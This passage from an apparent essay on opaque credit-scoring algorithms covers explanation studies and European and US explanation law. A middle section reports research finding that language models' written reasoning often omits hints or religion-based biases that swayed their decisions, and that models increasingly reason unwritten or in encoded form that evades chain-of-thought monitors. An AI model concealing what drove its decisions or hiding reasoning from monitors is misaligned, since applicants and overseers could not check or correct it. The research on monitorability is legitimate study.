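Feeling that one understands is some evidence of understanding. People who were more confident in their understanding also tended to read the charts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But a person could answer some of the accuracy questions, such as which feature came third in importance, from the order of the bars without knowing what the bars measure.

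### Newer studies of explanations

Recent experiments mostly use the same model and vary the explanation, so they can't refute the earlier results about readable models. They give a better idea of which explanations help.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, and a second got scores for each feature's importance. A third got a point counterfactual, which describes one changed house that would have received a different prediction. The fourth got an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature. A range could keep a loan applicant from narrowly missing one exact figure.

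Participants first estimated house prices while they could see the AI's prediction and any explanation their group was given. Only the group with intervals was significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation. Participants then guessed what the AI would predict for new houses without seeing its predictions or explanations, and no group did significantly better than any other. People with intervals also chose to rely on the AI more often, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

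Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so their claim that intervals are clearly superior is too strong. They also treat more accurate price estimates as a sign of understanding the model, but people could have improved their estimates just by staying closer to the AI's prediction, which was usually better than their own. The second task is a better test of understanding, and the explanations made no detectable difference there.

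Explanations often get more favourable results when studies ask people to rate their own understanding than when they test it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people who received explanations of a system's recommendations rated their understanding of the system at 3.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.12 without explanations. Charts, rules and plain language did about equally well. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) used both ratings and a six-question test to measure how well people understood a system that makes recommendations to groups. Neither written nor graphical explanations improved the ratings or the test scores.

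An explanation can also make people feel that they understand less. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with help from an AI. Those who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding the AI's information less well than those who received no explanation. If people usually overestimate what they know, the lower ratings may be more accurate.

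### How people fill the gaps

None of these participants read about a decision on an application like their own. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) came closer in *Explanation Navigator*. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees read explanations of a neural network's decision about "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31.

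Each participant saw three explanations, one at a time. The first was a SHAP chart. The second was a counterfactual, giving the smallest changes that would have raised Alex's score enough. The third was a set of curves, each showing how his score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. After each explanation, the researchers asked four questions, some of which participants couldn't answer from that explanation. The table gives the number of people, out of nine, who drew an unsupported conclusion instead of recognising that they didn't have enough information.

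| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most to Alex's score? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature raise or lower his score? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this feature raise or lower his score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could he change to score 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

People generally found the answer when an explanation contained it, but made up a rule for getting one when it didn't. With the curves, for instance, all nine people judged a feature's importance by the steepness or shape of its curve. They also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other people.

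Xuan and colleagues may even be too generous in the last column. Participants worked out how Alex could reach 50 by adding up the effects of several changes. But each curve varies only one feature, and in a neural network the combined effect of several changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Such mistakes could lead people to make bad decisions. The invented lender's applicant with a debt of 2.2 scores 1.6 less than someone with the same income and a debt of 0.5. A SHAP chart that used the person with less debt as its reference would correctly attribute the whole difference to the applicant's debt. If he read the chart as four of the nine participants did, he might pay off a little debt and end up with a lower score.

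The researchers next showed the participants all three explanations at once, which together answered every question. Many stuck to their favourite explanation and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations also often failed to correct them, because it didn't tell them why their first inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first tells users what the current explanation can't show, and why, and then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. As the earlier findings on overload suggest, showing people less may help them notice what matters, but they also need to know what an explanation can't show.

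Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, complained that it was unclear how changes other than the one an explanation suggested would affect the decision.

The interviews are good evidence of how such mistakes arise, but nine people are too few to show how common they are. The participants were also reasoning about Alex, not themselves. A person refused credit might read more carefully, or might be more inclined to see what she hopes for.

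### Predicting a decision and contesting it

An applicant who can predict a lender's decisions may still be unable to contest one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* describes an applicant who contests a refusal as claiming that she would have repaid the loan. To support that claim, she needs evidence that the decision was wrong, and knowing exactly how the lender reached it may not provide any. She may also be able to prove that a clerk entered somebody else's debts without knowing how the model works.

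*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that few authors have said what it means for an explanation to enable people to contest a decision. It adds that other information can help, such as how uncertain the model was in a particular case.

None of the experiments asked people to contest a decision about themselves. The closest tasks were spotting the overpriced apartment and the false ages, and in both, people often missed the problem even with a readable display. Unlike these participants, a refused applicant already has a reason to suspect a mistake and knows the facts of her own life, so the experiments may underestimate how much a visible formula would help her.

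### What the designs cannot separate

To find out whether the model or the explanation matters more, researchers would need to vary them independently. They could take a simple model and a complex one, explain each with the same kind of letter, and disclose each model in full to other participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues independently varied the length and visibility of a formula, but both of their models were linear and neither came with a separate explanation. Bell and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues changed the model and the display together. Röber and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues used a single model in each study, so they couldn't test whether a simpler one would have helped more.

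Even a better experiment would have to present the model to people in some way, so a defender of the algorithm view could blame the diagram if participants misread a decision tree, or say that they understood only the explanation if they did well with a neural network.

The groups that never saw a formula avoid some of this difficulty, since they had to learn from the model's predictions. The two-feature model had only a small advantage in these groups, which suggests that a simpler model helps people little when they can't see its formula. But this was a weak test, because the two models made the same rounded predictions on the ordinary apartments, so participants had almost the same behaviour to learn from either model.

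## What changes when a language model explains its own decision?

In the experiments so far, a person or a separate program produced the explanation. A bank could instead ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide on the application and give its reasons. The model that refused the applicant would then also write the letter. This looks like an advantage, since people who want to know why a loan officer refused someone usually ask the loan officer.

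A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text so far. It writes its reasons the same way it writes its decision, so the reasons can be clear and well argued whether or not they describe the computation that led to the decision.

### Explanations from outside

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls a model's explanation of its own answer an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to explain. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, another run of the model produces the explanation. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the values computed inside the network, and Sarkar argues that the model can't access these while it generates text. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may change the answer, but it doesn't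 make the explanation any better grounded.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. This was more a false assurance than a false explanation, but the lawyer made the same mistake of treating a model's second output as a check on its first.

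The argument is too strong in two places. First, a model could describe its decision correctly without access to its own workings. If the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal, and she would have got the loan with smaller debts, she has a causal explanation by Vaassen's test, even if the model was only predicting what loan officers usually write. Sarkar himself mentions a study in which models' own accounts of which inputs mattered did about as well as LIME.

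Second, while a language model writes its reasons, it can draw on some of the values it computed while reading the application, because its attention layers carry information from one position in the text to later ones. Experiments can test whether it uses those values to describe its own workings.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku explained an answer with how it computed that answer. When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

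Single units in a language model typically respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates them with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They found two paths running in parallel:

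- On the rough path, features for the approximate size of the two numbers led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature for that pair, like an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5".

Together these gave 95. Nothing in the trace corresponded to carrying a 1. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model described the school method.

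A path in the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers also intervened in the real one. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the exact path largely shut down, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the final 9 instead produced 91. If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the final 8 in the first answer, but the second answer would have been 92. Better evidence for two separate paths is that suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the rough path and left the exact one alone.

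The model's account of its method was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9. The account was also a valid proof that the answer is 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it was partly wrong because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. The mistake does no harm here because anyone can check the sum, but an applicant has no comparable way to check that her debts justified a refusal.

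### Do models mention what influenced them?

Many newer models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This changes the situation Sarkar described, because the model uses this text as input while it generates the rest, so the text may be one of the causes of the decision.

Researchers at Anthropic tested how much a model's written reasoning reveals in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

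Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, some of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and another language model judged whether its written reasoning showed that it had relied on the hint. The judge found that it did in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models didn't reveal their use of the hint noticeably more often.

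| What the hint claimed | Switched answers in which the working acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

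(The sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options, caused too few switches to analyse.)

These figures don't show that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new test, but Young had worded the hints more explicitly. The result also depends on the judging method. A second method, combining a keyword search with a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The tests show that omissions are common, but not exactly how common.

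Using a keyword search, Young also found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. This finding matters more to an applicant, because a bank would probably send her something like the final answer. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt only asked them to select an option, so they may have left it out because the task didn't require it.

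*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that need opposite answers, and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but still weren't completely faithful.

### Two applications that differ by one sentence

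Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences on language models' decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. A language model reads some of the applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, their program then produces two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other and the model making the decisions cites the factor as a justification in no more than 30% of the flips.

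Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Even that count is generous, because it treats dismissing religion as "not a factor" as citing it.

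The result is better evidence about the model's general behaviour than about any one refusal. The published figures imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some flips were therefore probably due to chance, and nobody could tell from a single pair that religion had decided the outcome.

The omission does not make the stated reason false. The refused applicant might well have got her loan with a lower debt ratio. But she might also have got it if the sentence about religion had been different, and that would give her a much better reason to complain.

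Models also give inaccurate general descriptions of how they decide. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, on immigration decisions. The models stated that gender should not influence such decisions, yet they slightly favored women when they had to choose between applicants.

### Reasoning that is missing or unreadable

A model's written working might be more trustworthy when the problem is too hard to solve without it, because the model can't have settled on the answer first and made up the working afterwards. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary working can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases of this in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

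Models also need written working less and less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes.

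OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to reason without writing it down partly to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can do more of this unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining. This evidence suggests that this kind of opacity will grow as models improve, unless developers prevent it.

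A loan application is surely easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could probably decide it before writing anything. The reasons it then wrote might have played no part in the decision. The applicant therefore gets little assurance from the fact that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

A model's reasoning can also contribute to its answer in a form that people can't read. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret. Some newer designs use latent reasoning, which replaces most of the words with a small number of internal states. This reduces the computation needed, but people can't read these states, so researchers have to examine them directly or translate them back into words.

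Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much it matters whether a model reasons in words when a monitor tries to detect that the model has relied on a hint. On maths problems and general questions, detection depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals. This would surprise anyone who assumes that readable reasoning is the main thing to protect, though it may not hold outside their setup.

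Developers have some control over how informative a model's written reasoning is. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a useful but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training can make a model's reasoning more informative about what it will do. Such training could make the reasoning a better guide to the decision, but a bank would still have to check each reason before passing it on.

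### A refusal written by the model that made it

Suppose a language model refuses our applicant and writes that her debts are too high for her income. On the algorithm view, this explanation doesn't change how opaque the model is. But it's unclear what counts as the algorithm here. If the model wrote out its working before deciding and used that text as input, the text was part of the process that led to the refusal, and anyone can read it. A supporter of the algorithm view could reply that the steps that produce each word are still hidden.

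On the explanation view, the refusal is no longer opaque to her if the stated reason is true, even if it is an exoplanation in Sarkar's sense. The bank can test the reason by resubmitting her application with smaller debts. It should run both versions many times, because a language model may make different decisions on the same application. If smaller debts raise the approval rate from 10% to 80%, the reason in the letter is true and useful to her. If they make no difference, the letter is as misleading as the one that gave her debts as the reason when the real reason was her postcode.

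On the relational view, the same text can answer one question and leave another open. Suppose a benefits agency must turn down anyone with savings above $10,000, and a model refuses a claimant because she has $12,000. She knows her savings and can look up the rule, so she can tell whether the refusal was justified even if she knows nothing about the model. Sarkar similarly argues that people who use models to write spreadsheet formulas mostly need to know what the formula does, not how the model produced it.

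An inspector who suspects the agency's model of being stricter with foreign-sounding names could read a thousand such letters without finding out whether it is. Every refusal might be correct under the rule, even if the model overlooked the same excess savings in other people's files. The loan applicant is worse off than the claimant, because calling a debt ratio "too high" is a judgement and not a rule, and Claude Sonnet 4 argued for opposite decisions from the same ratio.

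### Does looking inside remove the opacity?

If a model's own account is unreliable, experts could examine its computation instead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the addition research, says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us", the model's developers. Anthropic argues that seeing the mechanisms would let people check whether a model deserves their trust. If Anthropic's tools let experts explain why a model gives its answers, the model would become less inference-opaque in Søgaard's sense without any change to its weights.

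But these tools produce another explanation, which few people could follow. The trace describes a replacement model, so like any surrogate, it may not be faithful to the original. Lindsey and colleagues can't interpret the part of the computation that their features don't reproduce. They also take the attention patterns from the original model as given, so a trace doesn't show why the model attended to one part of a text rather than another. They discard the less important features and group the rest by hand. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

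Such a trace is better than the model's own account because experts can test it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace suggested an intermediate step, "Texas". The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much like Vaassen's test for a cause, applied to a step inside the network. On the relational view, the experiment made the model less opaque to those researchers, but only for that answer.

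Someone would still have to turn the trace into a letter for the applicant, and that person could make mistakes or leave things out. If she only wants to know what would have got her the loan, trial applications would show this more directly. Tracing could help most with influences that nobody has thought to test. The program that Arcuschin and colleagues built can find a bias only if a language model has proposed it first, whereas a trace might reveal one that no person or program had proposed. But tracing succeeds on one prompt in four, so a bank that relied on it could not explain most of its refusals.

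## Does the law require an intelligible algorithm or an intelligible explanation?

A legislature could forbid banks to use models that nobody can follow, or let them use any model as long as they explain each application they refuse. Statutes and judgments seldom discuss what opacity is, so we have to infer an answer from the duties they impose.

Two hypothetical lenders illustrate the difference between requiring an intelligible algorithm and requiring an intelligible explanation. One uses a black box but explains each refusal clearly and accurately to the applicant. The other uses a short points formula but tells applicants nothing they can use. The first lender should have trouble complying with a rule about the algorithm, and the second with a rule about explanations.

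### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her attempts to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading European ruling on explanations of automated decisions.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect them. The duty to provide this information can fall on a credit agency as well as the business that uses its scores. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a business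 relies heavily on the score.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her more, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. In 2019 the court found the company had broken the GDPR. The company still told CK nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided it had done enough, so she took the case back to court.

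The Vienna court that heard CK's new case asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

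The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that her credit was very good, yet she was refused because of the actual assessment. Her case is a real counterpart to the bank's clear but false letter, and simpler wording would not have helped her.

### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Spanish significant information, while the English word can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered what the information is for. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view on it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

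They concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", though the article doesn't use the word "explanation". The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and it must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. So a bank can't meet its duty by sending an applicant the million weights of its network, and it can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complex.

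The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to Vaassen's account of causal explanation. But the ruling doesn't specify which change in the data the company should describe. The invented lender could probably satisfy the judges by giving the man with a debt of 2.2 either the reassuring statement about owing 1.0 or the revealing one about owing 2.5.

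The ruling also does more to require a true explanation than to help people check one. The words "actually applied" exclude an account based on a surrogate that reaches the same decision for different reasons. The judges added that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it obtained the result of its actual assessment, if that result differed from what it had told CK. But they did not adopt the expert's list or say that an explanation must contain enough information for its recipient to verify it. Someone who receives a consistent but false explanation may have no reason to doubt it.

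The judgment doesn't forbid any kind of model, but it may restrict the choice indirectly, because a company that can't accurately explain its network's results can't comply and can't use complexity as an excuse. The company would have to find a better way to explain the results, use a simpler model, or stop making the decision automatically.

### Italian teachers and an undisclosed rule

The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), a judgment of Italy's highest administrative court, requires more openness about the algorithm itself. In 2016 the education ministry used a program to assign recently hired teachers to posts around the country. The program sent some of them further from home than the provinces they had asked for, even though those provinces had vacancies. The teachers did not know what rule it followed. The ministry replied that the algorithm only put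 the ministry's own instructions into mathematical form.

A lower court had ruled for the teachers, partly because it held that computers should only assist officials in administrative procedures. The Consiglio di Stato also rejected the ministry's arguments, but it was more favourable to automation. It said that public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate standardised procedures and may use algorithms even for discretionary decisions. It set two minimum conditions. People must be able to know the algorithm and its criteria fully in advance, and the public body must be able to check that the results are logical and lawful, so that it remains responsible for them.

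Under the first condition, people must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how it was developed, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it follows and which data it uses as relevant. The public body must also explain the algorithm by translating the "technical formula" into the legal rule behind it, so it owes people both disclosure of the algorithm and an explanation they can understand. In the teachers' case, the problem was secrecy rather than complexity, since the program was supposed to assign posts by objective criteria that the ministry could have published.

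The requirement is harder to apply to machine learning. Sola (2020), in *La giurisprudenza e la sfida dell'utilizzo di algoritmi nel procedimento amministrativo*, comments that the rule in a program used for administrative decisions is still a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies. That describes the ministry's program well, but no official writes the rule that a neural network learns from past cases, so there may be no legal rule to translate the formula back into. An agency could instead summarise the network's behaviour accurately, but it might struggle to show that anyone could have known all the criteria in advance.

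The two conditions have had influence beyond this case. Italy's 2023 code on public contracts includes similar principles for automated procedures.

### French limits on systems that change themselves

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council barred public bodies from using some self-learning algorithms as the sole basis for decisions about individuals. It was reviewing a law that allowed public bodies to make certain decisions of this kind solely by algorithm. The law's opponents argued that self-learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so officials might not know which rules had led to a decision.

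In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. An agency must keep control of its system and of any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case. The Council inferred from this duty to explain that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

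The Council's requirements don't ban machine learning. A benefits agency could train and test a network, then stop it from learning so that it no longer revises its own rules. It is less clear that the agency could meet the Council's other requirements, because the Council assumed that agencies define the rules and criteria in advance, and few agencies could explain a large network's result in detail.

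The restriction isn't a ban on complexity either. Suppose the agency used a five-item points formula, and a program adjusted the points every night without anyone's approval. The formula would be readable on any given day, but the agency still couldn't use it as the only basis for a decision.

The law also provides protections that don't depend on understanding the algorithm. If someone appeals to the agency, it must reconsider her case without relying solely on the algorithm. A claimant with a strong case may gain more from this new decision than from an explanation of the old one. If she goes to court, the judge can require the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

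### Three responses to trade secrecy

Secrecy, one of Burrell's three causes of opacity, is the easiest for a court to remove, because the information already exists. But companies often argue that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, and the three rulings differ on this argument.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about the use of their data if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Secrecy may limit what she receives, but it shouldn't lead to a refusal to tell her anything.

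The Consiglio di Stato gave no weight to the confidentiality of the companies that supply software to public bodies. It reasoned that companies that put their tools at the service of public authority accept the transparency this requires. Sola thinks intellectual property needs further consideration, and cites an earlier decision by a Rome court that let people see and copy protected material as far as they needed it to defend their interests.

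In France, a public body may keep an algorithm's operating principles secret where the law protects them, but then it can't base individual decisions solely on that algorithm. This rule is sensible because the public body can keep its secret by involving a person in the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will do more than approve the algorithm's result.

The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the case for secrecy is often weak. Trade secrecy is supposed to give innovators time to recover their investment before rivals copy them. This time is usually limited, because rivals can buy a product and take it apart, or invent the same thing themselves. But a lender uses its scoring model in private, the results are scattered among thousands of applicants, and rivals may lack the data to build a similar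 model. The lender's secret can therefore last much longer than its investment justifies. When a government commissions a custom system, the price can cover development, so the supplier doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs.

### Design and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates the design of a system from the explanation of a decision. Article 13 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems (providers) to make them "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them (deployers, such as banks) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk.

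Article 13 is about design, but its test for transparency is what the deployer can understand. This fits the relational view better than the algorithm view. The same network could satisfy or violate Article 13 depending on whether it came with instructions and tools that let the bank interpret its scores. The article does not entitle the applicant to an explanation, even if the bank understands the system perfectly.

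Under Article 86, an applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right can cover decisions that aren't fully automated, such as a loan officer's decision based on a score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so fully automated refusals fall mainly under the GDPR. Article 86 also sounds less demanding than the GDPR. A bank might describe the system's role by saying that it gave the loan officer a score, without explaining why the score was low. The courts would have to decide whether that explanation is "meaningful".

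The two articles now apply from different dates. Both were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and other listed uses only from 2 December 2027. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers postponed these duties because technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

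Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the provisions classifying systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. If courts reject this argument, applicants will have a right to explanations sixteen months before developers have to design systems that help banks provide them.

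### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The bank that Besold and Uckelman imagined, which told an applicant only that the algorithm gave a "no", would therefore break US law.

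The reasons can still be brief. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The omission does little harm when the direction is obvious. But if the invented lender wrote only "debt" to the man with a debt of 2.2, he would naturally draw the wrong conclusion about what to change.

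The commentary also suggests ways for lenders with scoring systems to choose which reasons to give. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just qualified or for all applicants. These comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, so US law accepts more than one correct list of reasons. SHAP's explanation similarly depends on the reference applicant.

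The duty is still in force, and Cofone and Strandburg describe it as current law. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies responsible for the Act, said that lenders can't use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute.

Cofone and Strandburg note that US employment and housing law, by contrast, prohibits reliance on characteristics such as ethnicity, gender and disability but doesn't require decision-makers to disclose their criteria. Such rules restrict what an algorithm may do without requiring anyone to understand it. An employer could use a secret black-box algorithm and still comply, though a rejected candidate would have trouble finding out whether the employer had complied.

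### How the two lenders would fare

The table shows how each rule would apply to the two imagined lenders. The entries for the Italian and French rules show how they would apply if a public body made the decisions.

| Rule | Black box with a clear, accurate account | Simple model with no usable account |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Complies | Does not comply |
| Consiglio di Stato | Doubtful, because people must be able to know the criteria in advance | Does not comply |
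| French Constitutional Council | Complies only if the agency controls every change and can explain the result in detail | Does not comply |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Complies if the deployer can interpret and properly use the output | Can comply, because the duty is not owed to the applicant |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Complies | Does not comply |
| US credit law | Complies | Does not comply |

Most of these rules concern the explanation. A lender that gives no explanation cannot defend itself by showing that its model is simple, except under Article 13. None of the rules bans black boxes altogether, and none includes Rudin's proposed ban on using them where an interpretable model performs as well. The Italian and French rulings come closest to regulating the algorithm, perhaps because public bodies exercise legal powers and have to show that they acted within them. A private lender has more freedom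 to choose its criteria.

The answers for the black box assume that the lender's account is true. That is harder to achieve than the table suggests, because LIME, SHAP and other methods often disagree or fail to match the model. A lender could sincerely believe it complies and still send out false reasons.

### Opacity as a decision-maker's choice

These duties give organisations an incentive to say that their systems are too complex or too sensitive to explain. Cofone and Strandburg regard such claims as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal who can't easily check its work. They treat the public as the principal and lenders, employers and government agencies as its agents. Private companies fit this description less obviously than government agencies do, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give companies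 duties to the public too. They acknowledge that people disagree about how far those duties should extend.

On this account, an organisation can serve its own interests both when it designs a system and when it decides what to reveal. It may choose a cheap, inaccurate model because the mistakes mostly harm applicants, then keep the model secret to hide its inaccuracy. Even technical opacity is partly a choice, since the organisation may have picked a complex model where a simpler one would have performed nearly as well.

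Automation doesn't remove these incentives. Amazon developed a program to screen job applicants' CVs, but it disadvantaged women because the company had trained it on its own biased hiring records. Individual managers had made the earlier hiring decisions, but the program's bias came from the company's choice of training data. Amazon could have disclosed that choice to an outside reviewer even if nobody could follow the program's calculations.

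Organisations also defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system. New York City doesn't tell parents how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers, partly for this reason. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure causes serious gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The criteria are imperfect substitutes for what the organisation really wants to know.
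- People can change the characteristics that the organisation discloses.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves people's results without making them any more deserving.

An applicant who pays off her debts to get a loan usually becomes a safer borrower, so this isn't gaming. She can't change her age or control which past borrowers the bank used to train its model. The bank could therefore disclose a good deal with little risk of gaming. Vaassen's students who join a debating club only to get a better result from GOV-1 are a better example of gaming, because joining is easy and may not make them better at the job.

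Cofone and Strandburg propose that disclosure should begin with facts that don't reveal how the model works, such as its error rates and how its decisions are distributed among social groups. If the results differ sharply between groups, or if the model makes one type of error far more often than another, the organisation should have to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. Different audiences could receive different information. A regulator might see material that would be risky to give competitors, while applicants might learn which factors they can improve.

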